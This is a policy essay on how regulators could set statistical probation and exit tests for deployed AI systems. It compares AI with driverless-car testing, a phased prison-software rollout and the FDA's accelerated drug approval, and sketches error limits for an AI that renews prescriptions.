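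For the worst harms, the amount of testing required becomes impractical. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show they were no worse. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet.

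Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are almost the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but the company accumulated them by carrying passengers for years, so no regulator could have demanded that evidence before letting it start. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles are enough to test the injury rate. A regulator can therefore use injuries as a stand-in for deaths if it has good reason to think that a car that causes fewer injuries will also cause fewer deaths.

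### Errors the reviewers never see

These calculations assume that somebody checks every case. Suppose an AI gets one decision in 1,000 dangerously wrong and reviewers read a random tenth of its decisions. Any given decision then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being both wrong and in the sample. Over 1,000 decisions, the chance that reviewers read even one of the errors is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

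For the reviewers to have a 95% chance of reading at least one dangerous error, the system would need to make about 30,000 decisions. Those would include about 30 dangerous errors, and the reviewers would see around three of them.

A second AI can help by checking everything and passing the doubtful cases to people. Adding more AI judges helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges was worth about two independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5% of the items. People still need to check a random sample to find out what the AI judges miss.

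### When 3,000 cases count for less

The rule of three also assumes that each case is a fresh test. Suppose the 3,000 cases come from 120 clinics, with 25 from each. Patients at one clinic tend to be alike, and so do the notes their doctors write, so the 25th case there adds less information than the first. Kaur uses a standard correction:

effective cases = cases ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of cases in each group and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 cases are worth about 880 independent ones, which rule out only error rates above about 0.34%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation, but similar cases always make a clean record less convincing. A trial at a single hospital also can't show how much results vary between hospitals. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) makes the same point about AI benchmarks that draw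 their questions from only a few sources.

A company can also get a clean record by trying repeatedly. If the rule requires 3,000 clean cases in a row and the company can restart the count after each error, a system that errs once in 1,000 cases will pass after about 19,000 cases on average, without improving. Restarting is fair after a real repair, but otherwise the earlier errors have to count.

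Checking the results every week and stopping when they look good causes a similar problem, although statisticians can correct for it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces an upper limit on the chance that the next case will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. That chance is arguably what a regulator most wants to know at the end of a probation, and the limit stays valid however often the developer checks.

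### Which errors, and which version

An accuracy figure alone can hide the most serious errors. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) scored the severity of errors made by 21 open-weight language models. In 85 of the 210 pairs, the two models had similar error rates but clearly different patterns of severity. For example, one model might mostly get dates wrong, while another with the same error rate invents court rulings.

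In medicine, *First, do NOHARM* (2025) found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Most were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed. A reviewer who only asks whether the AI's advice was wrong could easily miss them. Error rates also depend on which cases are tested. In *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a panel of AI judges rated 13.4% of one model's answers as critically harmful on one set of medical questions and 2.9% on another. A company could therefore probably get the result it wanted if it were allowed to choose the test cases.

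Updates can also introduce new errors. One caused Waymo's school-bus fault, and *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that no single warning sign reliably predicts which cases a new version will start to get wrong. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured these regressions in models that judged whether documents were relevant to a search. With one set of instructions, moving from Meta's Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the old version's correct judgements. The upgrade was still an improvement overall, since going back would have lost 21.8% of the new version's correct judgements. But if the limit for dangerous errors is 1 in 1,000, even a much smaller loss could exceed it.

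The operator may not know that the system has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small trial in which code from one of Anthropic's models passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, which suggested an unannounced change.

As with the FDA's change plans for medical devices, a company could release an updated version if it passed agreed tests, including all the old cases. The regulator could then require closer review for a few weeks. It could restart the probation count only when the company replaces the underlying model.

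### Four phases at Recidiviz

Recidiviz, a non-profit that makes software for American prisons and probation services, has a working scheme with most of these features. One of its AI tools transcribes meetings between officers and the people they supervise, and pulls out the important points. A mistake can be serious, because a note that wrongly records drug use could cost somebody their freedom. Inagaki (2026), in *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully*, describes four phases:

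| Phase | Officers using it | Most meetings a week | What people review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised | 1–2, with Recidiviz staff present | 20 | Everything, within two working days |
| 2. Limited | Up to 5 | 50 | Everything, while an AI judge runs in parallel |
| 3. Capped | Up to 10 | 200 | 10%, including everything the AI judge flags |
| 4. General release | Up to 20 | No limit | A sample, while the AI judge checks everything |

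Reviewers sort the outputs by their likely effect. "Bad" means the output could lead officials to take the wrong action, "partial" means it has significant mistakes that cause inconvenience, and "good" means it is about as accurate as a human note-taker. The tool advances to the next phase only if the rates of bad and partial outputs are both below set limits, which get stricter with each phase. A sustained rise in errors sends it back a phase, even after general release.

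This is a much better design than a fixed number of cases followed by less review, because the tool advances based on its results. The design also sets separate limits for serious and minor errors. But the phases are small. At 50 meetings a week, it takes six weeks to collect the 300 clean cases needed to show that the rate of bad outputs is below 1 in 100, and more than a year to show that it is below 1 in 1,000. Phase 3 handles four times as many meetings, but people review only about 20 a week. If most of those are meetings the AI judge flagged, few randomly chosen ones are left for finding errors the judge missed.

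Inagaki doesn't give the limits, and Recidiviz's own staff do the grading. A non-profit may be fairly trustworthy in that role, but a regulator writing rules for everyone can't assume every operator will be.

### Medicines on sale before the proof

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let companies sell some drugs before proving that they help patients. Under this program, called accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on a stand-in measure, such as whether tumours shrink. It must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better.

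The agency had granted 344 of these approvals by the end of 2024, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*. It had converted 189 (55%) to full approval, 45 (13%) had been withdrawn, and 110 (32%) were still pending. About four in five of the drugs with a final decision had therefore won full approval. Ronnebaum's *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, which covers approvals through the end of 2025 but excludes vaccines and gene therapies, found that 60% had been converted and 14% withdrawn.

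*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to drugs gave 911,000 cancer patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022. But a drug can pass its probation without evidence that it extends life. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA later made permanent, and only a third of the confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer.

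The delays are the clearest warning for AI. HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 104 approvals still had unfinished trials in 2022. Of those, 35 were past their original deadline, four of them by between five and nearly 12 years. Public insurance programmes had spent more than $18 billion in four years on the drugs with overdue trials. Once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to finish the trial quickly, and patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not get the drug.

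Starting the confirmatory trial early seems to shorten a drug's probation a great deal. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues found that full approval took a median of 2.8 years when the trial was already running at the time of the first approval, and 5.6 years when it wasn't. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) reports that for drugs that eventually failed, the wait was 3.8 years when the trial was already running and 7.3 years when it wasn't. Companies with promising drugs may start their trials sooner, which would explain part of the gap for approved drugs but not the gap for failed ones.

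Congress changed the rules in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, the FDA must now set the conditions of any required trial by the day it approves the drug, and it can require the trial to start before approval. It can withdraw a drug faster if the trial fails or the company doesn't pursue it diligently. Companies must report on the trial's progress every 180 days.

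The change seems to have made some difference. Manufacturers have fought a withdrawal only three times. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the two cases under the old rules took 11 and 30 months, while the one under the new rules took seven. But the agency still has to choose to act. In 2016 it approved Exondys 51, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, on very thin evidence. The company missed its deadline for confirming that the drug works, and still sells it.

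A drug on accelerated approval stays on the market until someone removes it. An AI system's permission could instead expire on a fixed date unless the system has passed its probation. The deadline could also be much shorter than for a cancer drug, since a company doesn't have to wait years to learn whether its AI renewed the wrong prescriptions.

### Writing the test

An exit test needs a limit for each class of harm, a number of cases, an evaluator who doesn't work for the operator, a date, and a rule for withdrawal. For an AI that renews prescriptions, the first two might look like this (the limits are invented):

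| Class of error | Limit | Errors allowed in 6,300 reviewed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Could put the patient in hospital | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| Needs a doctor to correct it | 1 in 100 | 49 |
| Inconvenient | 1 in 20 | 285 |

The allowances are lower than the limits alone would permit, because the system has to show with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below the limit. A system that makes a dangerous error once in 5,000 cases would pass the test in the first row about 87% of the time.

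At Doctronic's pace so far, 6,300 cases would take nearly eight years. It's better to discover that before the trial than three years into it, so that the regulator can run the AI on thousands of old refill requests in shadow mode, admit more clinics, or accept that physicians will have to keep checking every renewal. For the rarest harms, no trial could realistically include enough cases. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would require about 300,000 cases without the harm, so the regulator would have to rely on other evidence or keep the most dangerous drugs off the list permanently.

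The regulator should publish the limits, the definitions of each error and the method of analysis before the first patient arrives. Anyone who can choose the analysis after seeing the data has a good chance of finding one that looks favourable. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* reviewed 24 drugs and raised concerns about three. The FDA had assessed two of those three using analyses that weren't in the company's original plan.

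The evaluator should pick the cases as well as grade them. The operator can pay for the evaluation, but through a fee to the regulator, so that the evaluator doesn't lose the next contract for being strict.

The withdrawal rule should apply as soon as the system can no longer pass. In the example, the third dangerous error would put every renewal back under a doctor's review that day, and the company would have to repair the fault before starting a new count. The permission also ends if the system has not passed by the set date.

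Patients will need another service when an AI system is withdrawn at the end of its probation. In 2025 the FDA abruptly demanded that the maker of Elevidys, a gene therapy, stop shipping it after several patients had died of liver failure. Families campaigned to get it back, and the agency partly reversed its decision. A plan for moving patients, agreed at the start of the probation, would make it easier for a regulator to enforce its own deadline.

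### Do fixed tests favour large companies?

A large company can collect 6,300 cases in a week and easily afford to review them, but a start-up with three clinics might run out of money before it collects that many. Drug makers have had similar trouble. Stealth BioTherapeutics developed a treatment for a disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States, and laid off 30% of its staff after the FDA rejected the treatment. The company had planned to fund its confirmatory trial with money it would receive only after approval, which was hard to reconcile with the new rule about starting trials early.

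The objection is strong for rare diseases, where there are too few patients for a large trial. It is weaker for most AI services. At five minutes each, 6,300 reviews take 525 hours, or about $79,000 for doctors at $150 an hour. That is a significant expense for a small company but a modest one for a business that wants to treat patients without a doctor. Li and colleagues also show how a cheap automated judge can replace some of the human checks without weakening the statistical guarantee. A public body could cut the cost further by keeping a secret set of old cases and running every company's system on it.

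A small company could also seek permission to renew fewer drugs, such as only blood pressure pills, and leave out those whose errors are most dangerous and hardest to test for. It shouldn't get a higher error limit for the same drug, because a wrong dose harms a patient just as much when it comes from a small company.

Vague tests may favour large companies even more, since they can afford lawyers and lobbyists to argue about what "safe enough" means. A start-up at least knows what a published limit requires. The deadline is most likely to hurt a start-up unfairly, because it gets fewer cases a month. A regulator could allow one extension for a company that has too few cases but is still within its error limits, and keep the cap on patients until the company passes.
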